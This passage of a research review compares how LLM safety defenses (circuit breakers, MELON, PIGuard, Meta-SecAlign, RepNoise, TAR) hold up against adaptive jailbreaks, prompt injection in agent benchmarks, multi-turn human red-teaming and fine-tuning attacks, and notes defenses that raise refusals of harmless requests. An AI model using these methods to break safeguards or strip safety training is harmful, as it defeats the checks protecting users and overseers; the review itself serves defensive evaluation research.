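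The exchange also addressed the burden on ordinary users, because a model with circuit breakers refuses more of their requests. On a sample of 200 real conversations that a filter had rated harmless, Llama-3 refused 5.5%, the version with circuit breakers 9%, and Claude 3 Opus 20%. On the harmless prompts chosen to sound harmful, Claude 3 Opus refused only 9%, compared with 38.5% for the version with circuit breakers. A comparison of burdens should count these refusals against the defense. Even so, Confirm Labs considered the paper a major step forward.

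### Putting a price on an attack

Ehghaghi and colleagues propose measuring an attacker's effort in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a computer carries out. Running a model on a text takes about 2NL FLOPs, where N is the number of parameters and L is the length of the text in tokens. They add up the FLOPs used to run the target model, the judge and any model that writes the prompts. For GCG, they also count the FLOPs used to test 128 candidate changes at each step. They then plot the share of requests an attack has broken against the average FLOPs used, and read off the number of FLOPs at which that share reaches half.

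One of their comparisons shows why testing a single attack can't establish how much compute a defense forces an attacker to use. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of the open-weight model Qwen3-4B with additional safety training. On HarmBench, an attack built from prewritten templates needed 21.2 trillion FLOPs to break half the requests on the original model and 24.5 trillion on the safety-trained one. For PAIR, in which another model rewrites the request, the compute rose from 31.3 to 44.8 trillion FLOPs. GCG never broke half the requests on the original model within the allowed ten steps, but it did on the safety-trained model, using 189 trillion FLOPs. An attacker who wants to use the least compute will choose the templates, which needed about 16% more on the safety-trained model.

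These attacks also take little compute in absolute terms. A GCG run over 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor, or about one to three minutes per request. Tripling a time of one minute will not deter anyone who badly wants the answer. The runs lasted ten steps, compared with 500 in GCG's original configuration, so a value listed as infinite only means that the attack had not succeeded after ten steps.

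FLOPs are a suitable measure of an attacker's budget when the attacker runs the model on their own hardware. On a closed service, the developer runs the model, and the attacker pays per query and risks losing the account. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), a comparison of jailbreak defenses, gives competing attacks the same number of queries, citing API fees and the chance that repeated suspicious queries lead to detection. Such a query cap suits a closed service but not a downloaded model.

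### Twelve defenses and no limit on computing

The attacks that Nasr and colleagues ran all propose candidate prompts, score the results, and use the promising prompts to make better ones, over and over. Gradient attacks use the model's weights to compute changes to the prompt. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding it when they work. A search attack keeps a pool of earlier attempts and has a language model rewrite the best of them. In a public contest, people did the rewriting. For each defense, the team picked the method it thought most likely to succeed. The RL attacker also received the part of the defense's paper that explains how the defense works.

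Access to the model's weights made little difference in the one case where the paper reports attacks with and without it. The defense was RPO, which adds optimized text to the prompt to prevent harmful answers. The gradient attack, which uses the weights, succeeded against it on 96% of HarmBench requests. The RL attack, which used only the model's outputs and the probabilities it assigned to them, succeeded on 98%.

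The same RL method reached a 100% success rate against circuit breakers on HarmBench. This shows that text alone can break the defense, which the embedding attacks could not show. The attacker had 32 sessions of five tries for each request, and its score combined the judge's verdict with the probability the model gave to a harmful target text. It never changed the weights or the embeddings. From the description, each try appears to have been a separate prompt rather than a turn in a conversation, which would place the attack within the limits that Zou and colleagues set for their claims. With 160 tries per request, a judge's false alarms could inflate the success rate, but the team checked its successful attacks by hand. The result is strong evidence against the claim that circuit breakers stop harmful output whatever the attack.

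The paper gives less detail about the resources an attack needs. It tabulates query counts for the prompt-injection defenses, which it tested on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo. In this benchmark, a model does office, chat or travel tasks for a user while an attacker plants text meant to redirect it. The table shows some of the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model. The fixed attack is a template that comes with the benchmark, and the search attack could make up to 800 queries per scenario.

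| Defense | What it does | Ordinary tasks completed | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, search attack | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| MELON | Runs the model a second time on a decoy task | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
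| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

The paper's own figures allow a rough test of the cost standard. With the strongest defense in the table, a successful attack took about three and a half times as many queries, and the model completed about half as many ordinary tasks. Prompt Sandwiching added one query. Ehghaghi and colleagues think the underlying problem with optimistic evaluations is that they treat all queries as equally expensive, but defenses that failed after a few dozen queries would still look weak under a better unit. *AttriGuard* (2026), which introduces another prompt-injection defense, cautions that such a median covers only the scenarios where the attack succeeded, and so doesn't show how easily a defense breaks. PIGuard's median of 46 leaves out the 29% of scenarios in which the attack failed.

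The choice of underlying model mattered more than most of the defenses. With no defense, GPT-5 Mini resisted every fixed attack, and the search attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios after a median of 58 queries. With some defenses added, the search attack's rate fell to about half. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget, such as several independent runs per scenario, would also bring high success rates against GPT-5 Mini. This is plausible, but they stopped at 800 queries and did not run that experiment, so this part of their worst-case assessment rests on expectation. They also found that the search attack usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

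The team left out defenses that make the model plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because planted text can't change a plan already made and the attack would be certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Such defenses suit a limited set of tasks, and the team says that they noticeably reduce usefulness. The finding that none of the 12 defenses held applies to those that depend on a model or a detector recognizing bad text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a way to test defenses that restrict an agent's actions from outside the model, using an attacker who knows the policy. It leaves open how well these defenses withstand optimized attacks.

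### People against automated search

More than 500 people entered the contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the model's reasoning and actions, but they did not know which model they faced or that a defense might be in place. In the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the search attack attempted, the search succeeded in 69% within 800 queries, while at least one contestant succeeded in each scenario.

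The comparison favors the people, as the paper acknowledges. A scenario counted as broken if anyone solved it, and there were usually a few hundred contestants per scenario, while the search ran once. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best reached 75%, just above the search, and the other two did worse than it. Results from a crowd suit the worst-case standard, because a public service does face a crowd, but they overstate what a single attacker can do.

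The contest also recorded how many submissions succeeded, which is closer to a measure of the attacker's effort. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions worked without a defense and 0.4% worked against MELON, so a contestant would have needed about nine tries without the defense and 250 with it. With GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting, MELON made little difference (1.9% and 2.4%). PromptGuard appeared to help the attackers, since submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 9.3% of the time without it and 23.8% with it. These rates are weak evidence because they depend on who submitted and how often, and each defense had only one pair of tasks. Still, MELON's result with Gemini shows that a defense can fail the worst-case standard and still make an attacker need many more tries.

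### Keeping the defense secret

The clearest test of the dispute over attacker knowledge is *MELON* (2025), which describes a defense that runs the model once as usual and once with the user's request replaced by a neutral one. If the model tries to take similar actions in both runs, MELON reports an attack, because the instruction for those actions must have come from the untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues argue that this relies on the attacker not knowing about the neutral request.

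The search attack on Llama-3.3 70B succeeded in 76% of scenarios with no explicit knowledge of MELON. Some of its injected texts happened to work only in the real run. When the attacker was given the paper and the implementation, the rate rose to 95%, because the attacker soon found ways to make the injected text behave differently in the two runs. Secrecy therefore prevented about a fifth of the attacks, which is some protection but not nearly enough to rely on.

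Kerckhoffs's principle allows a defender to keep a small secret that is easy to replace, and the neutral request might qualify. The MELON paper prints its version in an appendix, but a company could write its own. A new request would probably not help for long, because at least one successful attack on MELON recognized the user's real task and treated every other task as the neutral request. Changing the request would not obviously have stopped that attack. However, an attacker using this method needs to know what the user asked for, which is often harder to find out than the neutral request.

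Nasr and colleagues gave some attackers more feedback than an outsider would normally have. The search attack received each detector's confidence score and whether it had raised an alarm. Data Sentinel, another of the 12 defenses, asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the untrusted text, and flags the text if the model fails. The RL attacker's reward included the probability the model assigned to that key, which someone planting text on a web page would not see. Its attacks got the system to carry out the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as on an undefended model. This is good evidence that the mechanism has a flaw, but it is less certain that an outsider could find the flaw with similar resources. The contestants give the worst-case side some support, because they produced 69 successful attacks on MELON without being told that it existed.

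Later papers state what the attacker knows in their threat models. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) assumes the attacker knows every technical detail except secret credentials, but can't see the weights. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tests one attacker who doesn't know the defense and another who refines an attack against each defense separately, using the defense's explanations or the agent's responses as feedback.

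### Replies from authors of the broken defenses

Two of the 12 defenses, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, train a model to ignore instructions in untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues succeeded in every case they tried against StruQ and in 96% of cases against Meta-SecAlign, for which the original paper had reported 2%. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is a reply by a team that includes people who had worked on the defenses and the attacks. Sizhe Chen and David Wagner had co-written Meta-SecAlign, and Chawin Sitawarin had worked with them on StruQ and run the search attack for *The Attacker Moves Second*.

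They accept that Meta-SecAlign was broken, writing that the strongest adaptive attacks succeed against it more than 95% of the time, and they blame two design choices. The training kept the model close to the undefended model's behavior on attacked inputs, which was insecure, and it used only weak, fixed attacks. The new method, SecPO, trains the model toward the answer the undefended model would have given without the attack, and it uses strong attacks, each the best of 240 tries. On AgentDojo, with 800 attempts allowed per task, the search attack that Sitawarin had run succeeded in 8.8% of cases against the new model and 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. The highest success rate across three adaptive attacks was 13.3% for the new model and 94.0% for Meta-SecAlign.

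Chen and colleagues also state their scope more fully than the earlier reports of near-zero rates did. They assume the attacker knows the user's request, the surrounding data and the format in which the model receives them. They exclude jailbreaks by the user and attacks that use the model's weights, the latter because they say gradient attacks produce unreadable text that a simple filter can catch. But Confirm Labs' attack on circuit breakers used the model's internal activations and still produced fluent prompts. Excluding these attacks is also awkward because Chen and colleagues release the model's weights. In an appendix, they report improved resistance to GCG and one other white-box attack, which only partly addresses the problem.

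Their results come from attacks that predate the defense, and the training used a related kind of search. Nasr and colleagues had warned against treating their attacks as a target for new defenses. The 8.8% is a real improvement under a stated budget, but no outside team has yet designed an attack specifically for this model.

*SecOPD* (2026), which proposes a competing method, tested Meta-SecAlign against three kinds of attack on another benchmark. Fixed attacks succeeded 28.9% of the time and a "basic adaptive" attack 5.5%, so the attack labeled adaptive made the defense look better than the fixed ones did. PISmith, an attacker trained against the defended model, succeeded 94.0% of the time, nearly the same as its 97.9% against the undefended model. Readers can learn little from the label "adaptive" unless a paper also reports how much optimization the attacker did.

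*AttriGuard* tests its defense against an adaptive attacker with 200 queries per scenario, then raises the limit to 500 to check that the low attack success rate does not depend on the cap. The extra queries noticeably helped attacks on older defenses but did not raise the success rate against AttriGuard. This answers the objection that the attacker ran out of tries, though it can't rule out that a different kind of attack would succeed.

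The attacker's budget still matters for the strongest current models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust model tested, with another copy of the same model as the attacker. It resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries and 66% at the full budget. A company that cuts off suspicious accounts early might reasonably plan around the 87% if attackers can't open new accounts or practice elsewhere.

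## Multi-turn conversations with human attackers

Nobody can dismiss an attack spread over several messages as unrealistic, because an attacker can ask a follow-up question without seeing a model's weights or editing its embeddings. The dispute is therefore about what the defenders had claimed. Zou and colleagues limited their claims for circuit breakers to single-turn conversations, in which the attacker sends one message and gets one answer, but they also called the method attack-agnostic, which a reader could reasonably take to cover longer conversations.

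### The Scale AI study

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested four defended models against experienced red-teamers, people who attack systems to find their weaknesses. Most of the red-teamers had already tested at least three leading models before release. The researchers, at the data company Scale AI, chose defenses that their designers had not tuned against one particular attack. All four were built on Llama-3-8B: circuit breakers, Cygnet, LAT (which trains a model to behave safely while its internal values are disturbed) and DERTA (which trains a model to refuse even partway through an answer).

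The red-teamers worked only through a chat window. They could not see the weights or word probabilities, edit the model's earlier replies or write the opening of its answer, though they could choose among three settings for how random the output was. For each of 240 HarmBench requests, one person had up to 30 minutes. Another could then start over, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected an apparent success. Li and colleagues compared the results with six automated attacks that each work within a single message, and also counted the requests on which at least one of the six succeeded.

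| ASR in percent | Circuit breakers | LAT | DERTA | Cygnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red-teamers, several messages | 51.7 | 75.4 | 87.9 | 70.4 |
| Any of the automated attacks | 8.3 | 10.0 | 68.3 | 0.0 |
| PAIR alone | 5.4 | 5.8 | 29.6 | 0.0 |
| GCG alone | 2.9 | 2.9 | 35.0 | 0.0 |
| Average minutes per human success | 13.9 | 17.3 | 12.6 | 16.5 |

The automated figures for Cygnet come from the circuit-breaker paper, because Cygnet was closed and Li's team attacked it only by hand. Single messages broke DERTA on two-thirds of requests, so its failure doesn't depend on multi-turn conversations.

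The judging was, if anything, stricter for the human attacks than for the automated ones. A person other than the attacker had to approve each human success, and GPT-4o then had to agree. GPT-4o's check removed between 6% and 12% of the approved cases. For the automated attacks, GPT-4o picked out apparent successes and a person checked them. The team published 537 successful conversations containing 2,912 prompts, including some against a model trained with the unlearning method RMU.

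Li and colleagues disclosed their results to the defenses' designers before release. They thank several of those designers, including Andy Zou and Long Phan of the circuit-breaker paper, for help and feedback.

### What else differed besides the turns

To separate the effect of multiple turns from the effect of human attackers, a researcher would need to test both people and automated attacks with one message and with several. Li and colleagues let people send several messages but limited automated attacks to one. They suggest testing people with a single message in future work and warn readers not to treat their results as a one-to-one comparison. They report that 91.6% of the successful HarmBench conversations took more than one turn, but this doesn't show that a single message would have failed, because people who are free to continue a conversation usually do.

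The red-teamers could also send any number of messages in their 30 minutes, while the automated attacks ran with default settings. A real attacker who wants one answer could spend days on it, so the human success rates may also be too low.

The average times are easy to misread because they cover only successes, and no attempt could last longer than 30 minutes. If one person tried each request and every failure used the full half hour, the time per success, including failed attempts, would be about 42 minutes against circuit breakers, 29 against Cygnet, 27 against LAT and 17 against DERTA. By this rough estimate, circuit breakers took the most work to beat, even though they had one of the shortest average times.

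The comparison between defenses is also less reliable because the red-teamers may have improved as they went. Their comments suggest that they attacked circuit breakers first, then DERTA, Cygnet and LAT. This could partly explain why they broke Cygnet more often than plain circuit breakers, even though Cygnet was the more robust of Zou and colleagues' two models against automated attacks. The comments also suggest another possible reason. Once the circuit-breaker model produced gibberish, the conversation was useless and the attacker had to start again, whereas Cygnet could refuse a request and continue the conversation.

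Li and colleagues also don't report a human success rate for the undefended Llama-3-8B, so their results don't show how much any of the defenses helped against a person in conversation.

### Separating turns from people

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft automated the Crescendo attack in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025). Crescendo starts with innocent questions and moves gradually toward the harmful one, building on the model's own replies. A language model wrote the messages over up to ten turns and could back up and retry up to ten times. The attack succeeded in 54.2% of runs against the circuit-breaker defense and 64.2% against the undefended Llama-3-8B.

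The 54.2% is close to the 51.7% that people achieved, so an attacker apparently doesn't need human skill. The comparison is rough, though, because Bullwinkel and colleagues used only ten requests and found that their automated judge's verdicts did not always fit their own definition of success. The ten-point difference between the two models comes from at most 200 runs on each and could be partly chance, but it is far smaller than the drop from 38.1% to 3.8% that Zou and colleagues reported for single messages.

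Multiple turns don't seem strictly necessary either. Nasr and colleagues ran a reinforcement-learning attack on circuit breakers, apparently with separate single messages, and it succeeded on every request when it had 160 tries. Much of the gap in Li's table therefore comes from the weakness of the six automated attacks, which neither held a conversation nor searched for long.

Sending the same request both in one message and over several is a cleaner way to measure the effect of multiple turns. Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, did this with requests that hid harmful words behind a word-substitution code. Across eight models, the average success rate was 21.0% for one message and 24.1% for several. The averages hide larger differences between models. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only over several messages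 and 8.3% only in one. Of those on GPT-3.5, a third worked only in one message and none only over several. The messages were fixed in advance, so the attacker could not react to replies, which is probably most of the advantage of a conversation.

Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, rewrote the human conversations from Li's dataset as single messages, using three fixed layouts. In twelve comparisons on four models without special defenses, the single message had a higher success rate than the original conversation six times and a lower one six times. The gain of up to 17.5 points emphasized in the abstract comes from taking the best of the three layouts for each conversation, which gives the single-message attacker three tries. Overall, the words seem to work about as well in one message as in several, at least on those models, although people had first found those words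 by talking to a model.

Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, separate finding an attack from carrying it out. They took successful automated conversations, deleted the earliest messages, and replayed the rest in a new chat. On average, about half of the messages were enough to get as far as the original had, and in 111 successful five-turn attacks the share was 51%. They note that the deleted messages may have been necessary for discovering the later ones. Replaying several shortened versions also raises the odds that a short one works by chance, so the true share may be somewhat higher.

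Extra turns can also give an attacker more tries. *AutoAdv* (2025), which introduces an automated attack, reports a success rate of 86% over five turns, against 35% for a single turn, and credits the conversation for the gain. If each turn were an independent try with a 35% chance, five turns would succeed 88% of the time. That estimate is too high when requests vary in difficulty, but repetition could still explain most of the gain without gradual persuasion. *David vs. Goliath* (2026), which trained one AI agent to jailbreak another, gave its single-message attacker a larger text budget. Peak success during training was 73.1% with one message and 77.4% with up to three.

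The interaction budget and the judge can affect an attack's measured success rate more than the choice of attack does. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran five automated multi-turn attacks twice, first in their original configurations with up to 50 interactions, then with at most ten and no restarts. Against GPT-5, XTeaming fell from 56.6% to 31.8%, while Crescendo stayed at about 24%. Requiring three judges to agree cut FITD's success rate against GPT-4o from 86.8% to 17.6%. With the small budget and all three judges required to agree, Crescendo still succeeded on 45.9% of requests against the undefended Llama-3-8B. PAIR, which also has a language model write its prompts but sends each one separately rather than in one conversation, scored 18.7% on that model in the circuit-breaker paper. The two studies used different sets of HarmBench requests and different judges,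 so the comparison only suggests that multi-turn attacks work better.

*APort Vault* (2026) found that the benefit of extra turns depended on the technique when attackers tried to get an AI agent to make unauthorized payments. One technique involving forged receipts succeeded once in 2,184 single-turn attempts and 112 times in 2,183 multi-turn attempts. Other techniques gained almost nothing from extra turns at the same difficulty levels. Averaging over all techniques would have made one weakness look like a general effect of multi-turn conversation.

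### Why circuit breakers weaken over a conversation

Zou and colleagues argued that the representations behind a harmful output don't depend on the attack that elicits it. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a similar assumption. They took the final, harmful answers from five successful Crescendo conversations and fed them back through the model, varying the number of preceding turns. They also trained a classifier to distinguish the representations of Zou and colleagues' harmful training texts from those of the harmless ones. For the model with circuit breakers, it was 99.9% accurate on unseen examples of the same kind.

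The classifier marked fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful as the model saw more of the conversation, and the largest drop usually came when the input grew from one turn to two. It marked many more tokens as harmful when a plain harmful request preceded the same answer. The answer's words were identical in every case, so the representation of a harmful output depends on what came before it. That contradicts the assumption behind calling the method attack-agnostic, at least for this attack. *GRAF* (2025) reports a slight shift of the same kind with its own attack, in which a longer dialogue history moved harmful requests closer to harmless ones inside the model.

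The accumulated context seems to matter more than the division into turns. Bullwinkel and colleagues pasted the whole conversation into one user message and got nearly identical results. They don't consider this a practical attack, because the attacker would have to write the model's side of the conversation. Hiding the model's earlier replies raised the harmful share in some conversations and barely changed it in others, so the model's own words are only part of the explanation.

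The evidence covers one attack and five conversations, and the attack succeeded in all five. Failed conversations would have been a useful comparison because the theory predicts that their answers stay in the harmful region. Bullwinkel and colleagues also acknowledge that the classifier may be detecting some other difference between its short training texts and long chats.

### Defenses that train on conversations

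If the training texts are too narrow, the obvious fix is to add conversations to them. *X-Boundary* (2025) still separates representations, but adds an explicit boundary between harmful ones and nearby harmless ones. Without this boundary, the model mistook nearby harmless text for harmful text. The paper reports the lowest rate of needless refusals and the best resistance to multi-turn jailbreaks among the methods it compared. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) trained image-and-text models on dialogues that get harder as they go on. On an outside benchmark, its 3-billion-parameter models had lower attack success rates at every dialogue length tested.

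Other methods monitor the conversation and decide after each message whether to block it. Wei and colleagues retrained one of these, TurnGate, using the outcomes of fewer later turns to train each decision. Performance barely changed, even when they trained each decision only on the outcome of its own turn. A defense can therefore base each decision on the whole conversation so far without being trained on everything that comes after it.

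Even when a threat model includes conversations, it can remain unclear which conversations count. *ShallowDefend* (2026) clearly limits its threat model to scripted multi-turn attacks that the evaluator replays unchanged, and lists adaptive attackers as an open limitation. Unlike a human attacker, a replayed script can't respond when the model refuses. The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks that Nasr and colleagues found for single inputs could easily reappear in conversations.

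Claims about a multi-turn defense need to specify the attacker's limits in more detail, because "multi-turn" covers very different amounts of effort. According to *TRACE* (2026), the standard protocol for Crescendo allows three conversations of up to ten turns per request, and another attack, ICON, allows up to six attempts. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) compares attacks more fairly by limiting multi-turn methods to one conversation of at most five turns and giving single-turn methods roughly the same number of calls to the target model.

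The number of turns still matters on recent models. Wei and colleagues ran the automated attack X-Teaming for five turns on 159 HarmBench requests, and it succeeded on 13.8% of them against GPT-5.6 Luna and 46.5% against Gemini 3.8 Flash. Continuing each failed conversation for five more turns raised those rates to 22.0% and 54.7%. Restarting from a shortened version of the most promising part raised them to 33.9% and 63.5%.

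### What a single-message test can still support

A paper that tested only single messages can still claim that those attacks succeed less often on the defended model than on the undefended one. Under the strict rule from Carlini and colleagues, Li's result for circuit breakers does not break the paper's single-turn claim. It does count against the broader description of the method as attack-agnostic, since the red-teamers used only text. The single-turn limit should appear next to the success rate, because most chatbot users send more than one message.

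A claim to resist only single-message attacks is useful for software that feeds a model one document at a time and keeps no history. Even there, a single message can carry the content of a whole conversation, as Ha and colleagues show with their rewritten prompts. A defender who makes this claim therefore has to test long messages that build up context. Single-message results also don't show which defense is better for a chatbot, since people broke Cygnet more often than plain circuit breakers in multi-turn conversations.

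## Fine-tuning attacks on tamper-resistant models

A little training on harmful examples usually removes a downloaded model's refusals, so an attacker doesn't have to trick it into answering. In 2024 two research teams tried to build models that would resist such training, using different methods called RepNoise and TAR. Both teams assumed an attacker who can change the model's weights, so neither could answer a successful attack by calling that access unrealistic, as the circuit-breaker paper did with embedding attacks.

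### RepNoise

Ordinary safety training, as the circuit-breaker team also argued, leaves a model's harmful representations in place. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, tried to erase them before release. They used pairs of texts in which the same harmful question has a harmful answer and a safe one, and trained the model to minimize

L = ℓ_stability + α·ℓ_noise − β·ℓ_ascent

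Here ℓ_stability is the model's usual prediction error on safe text, and keeping it low preserves general ability. ℓ_ascent is the same error on harmful answers, and the minus sign means that training increases it. ℓ_noise measures, layer by layer, how much the model's representations of harmful answers differ from random noise. The constants α and β are weights, set to 1 and 0.001 in the main experiment.

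If the representations look like the same noise whatever the text says, they give an attacker's training no information about the text to use. Raising the prediction error without the noise term gave some protection against weak attacks but none against strong ones. The defense also had to change the early layers, and it stopped working when Rosati and colleagues froze the first ten during the defensive training.

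They also argue mathematically that removing this information lowers the probability that fine-tuning reaches harmful weights. They treat fine-tuning as a path from the released weights to the harmful ones. To simplify the mathematics, they left out the randomness of training, reasoning that it would only lower that probability.

In Rosati and colleagues' threat model, the attacker has the model's weights and fine-tunes it on a set of harmful questions and answers. The defender can't intervene after release. The attack succeeds if the model's harmfulness rises above a threshold, and the defense works if reaching that threshold takes more training steps than the attacker can run. Rosati and colleagues don't say how many steps that is.

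The fine-tuning attacks on Llama-2-7B-chat used 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples and three learning rates. A classifier scored the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 1, and the table shows the averages. These are not attack success rates, though a high score means much the same thing. Both models scored 0.05 before the attacks.

| Learning rate | Harmful examples | Undefended | With RepNoise |
|---|---|---|---|
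| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 | 0.73 | 0.12 |

The defended model lost about one point on tests of general ability and learned harmless tasks as well as the original did. When the defensive training left out a category of harm, such as violence or privacy, and the attacker trained on that category, the score stayed at or below 0.14.

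Several limits on these results appear only in the experiments. Rosati and colleagues write that they picked the three learning rates arbitrarily, from a range where the attack works. Lower rates didn't make the undefended model harmful, and much higher ones often made its answers incoherent. In the main test, they trained the defense on the same examples that the attacker later used, which they call the best case for a defender. They warn in a footnote that stronger attacks, with a thorough search for good settings, can still succeed. In the limitations section, they add that higher learning rates with more data, or harmful questions from a different dataset, can defeat the method.

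### TAR

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which is mainly used to keep a model from regaining knowledge relevant to weapons. The team measured that knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions cover the expert knowledge surrounding the dangerous material, not the material itself. Random guessing scores 25%.

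The threat model gives the attacker unrestricted access to the weights and a limited computing budget. It excludes prompt-based jailbreaks and attackers willing to spend a large fraction of the model's original training cost, since they could train an unprotected model instead. Although the definition covers any change to the weights, the team tested only fine-tuning. The version of the paper that Qi and colleagues examined claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, while a later version gives 500 steps as an example of a reasonable budget.

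The training objective is

minimize over θ: λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR)] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain)

θ stands for the model's weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attacker has fine-tuned them. L_TR is low when the attacked model does badly on hazardous text (D_TR), and E averages it over many simulated attacks. L_retain is low when the model still predicts ordinary text (D_retain) well and its representations of that text have barely moved. The two λ values set the balance, and for biosecurity they were 4 and 1. The training goes as follows.

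1. The developer applies an ordinary safeguard that pushes the model's representations of hazardous text toward random vectors.
2. The developer runs several simulated attacks on the current weights. Each one fine-tunes the model for 64 steps.
3. For each attacked model, the developer works out which change to its weights would lower L_TR, and averages these changes.
4. The developer works out which change to the unattacked model would lower L_retain.
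5. The developer applies a weighted sum of both changes to the unattacked model and returns to step 2, for 750 rounds in all.

Step 3 computes a change for the attacked weights, and step 5 applies it to the weights from before the attack. The method treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights and uses the same change for both, because tracing the exact effect back through the attacker's 64 training steps would take a lot of computation.

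Earlier work had used the attacker's own training error, with the sign reversed, as the tamper-resistance loss L_TR. Tamirisa and colleagues found that this made the error explode during the attacker's first few steps but left it low afterwards, so the attacker soon recovered. They switched to a loss that rewards the attacked model for being as unsure as possible of its next word, and in their simulations this hindered the attacker for all 64 steps.

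Tamirisa and colleagues then attacked the finished model with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning that varied the learning rate, its schedule, the optimizer, the data and the batch size. The undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 70.5% of the biosecurity questions correctly. With TAR, it answered 28.1% correctly before the attacks and an average of 35.2% after them, compared with 61.3% for the best competing method. After the attacks, the TAR models averaged 27.1% on chemical security and 28.6% on cybersecurity. TAR also lowered scores on general-knowledge questions by 10.6 points on average. They also acknowledge that TAR's resistance varied against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and against some learning rates unlike those in the simulated attacks.

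TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, the average attack success rate on HarmBench was 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% with ordinary refusal training. Circuit breakers did worse than either, at 84.8%. The rate for RepNoise was 74.5%, though on an older Llama model. The TAR team had already found RepNoise of little use against their attacks.

### The re-evaluation

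Qi and colleagues tested the models both teams had released, using only fine-tuning attacks. Most of these were the teams' own attacks, rerun with one detail changed at a time. In the table, the RepNoise column shows harmfulness scores and the TAR column shows accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions. A high value in either column means the attack worked.

| What changed | RepNoise | TAR |
|---|---|---|
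| Nothing (the published results) | 0.08 to 0.13 | No recovery in two attacks, about 45% in a third |
| Shuffled data, five random seeds | At the two higher learning rates, the worst run almost matched the undefended model | Best run above 60% in all three attacks |
| A standard training program | As vulnerable as the undefended model | More stable attacks that largely restored the accuracy |
| A gentler learning-rate schedule | Not tested | Accuracy largely restored in every run |
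| The model's own chat format, without fine-tuning | Not tested | Above 45% on the first released version, no rise on the second |
| Training data unrelated to the harm | Harmful answers largely back after 100 harmless examples | Accuracy largely restored |

RepNoise's test code presented the attacker's examples in the same order every time and always chose the most probable next word when generating answers, so every rerun gave the same score. Qi and colleagues reproduced the published scores with this setup. They then shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the shuffling. The published scores were accurate for the one order tested and fell within the range of the new scores. TAR's code shuffled the data, but two faults could restore a fixed order or override the chosen seed.

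Randomness gives the attacker several different runs to choose from, and one success is enough because the attacker keeps the altered model. If each run had a one-in-three chance of breaking the defense, at least one of five would succeed 87% of the time. Rosati and colleagues had reasoned that randomness would only make a harmful outcome less likely, which may be true of a single run.

The training program mattered partly because the one supplied with RepNoise had a bug. It trained the model to predict every token in a batch, including the filler tokens that pad short texts to equal length, which wasted some of the attacker's training. When Qi and colleagues replaced it with Hugging Face's widely used training program, the attack became stronger and more consistent. They also found that 75.3% of the test questions appeared in the data used for both defense and attack, although Rosati and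 colleagues write that they always tested on unseen examples. Qi and colleagues kept the overlapping data in their main comparison to stay close to the original, so the overlap affects both teams' scores.

Qi and colleagues changed the schedule after studying how TAR works. When someone fine-tunes the released model, the first few updates are so large that they damage it and the training error jumps. Tamirisa and colleagues had changed their loss function to avoid a defense that only disrupts an attacker's first steps, but the released model still seems to depend on such a disruption. When Qi and colleagues started with smaller updates, the jump largely disappeared.

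The chat-format test did not change the model's weights. The standard WMDP test gives the model a bare question and checks which of the letters A to D it gives the highest probability. Qi and colleagues wrapped the same question in the format that Llama-3 expects in conversation, then had GPT-4o or a person read the answer from the model's full reply. The first TAR model scored above 45% this way, compared with about 25% on the standard test, so it had kept more of the knowledge than its standard score indicated.

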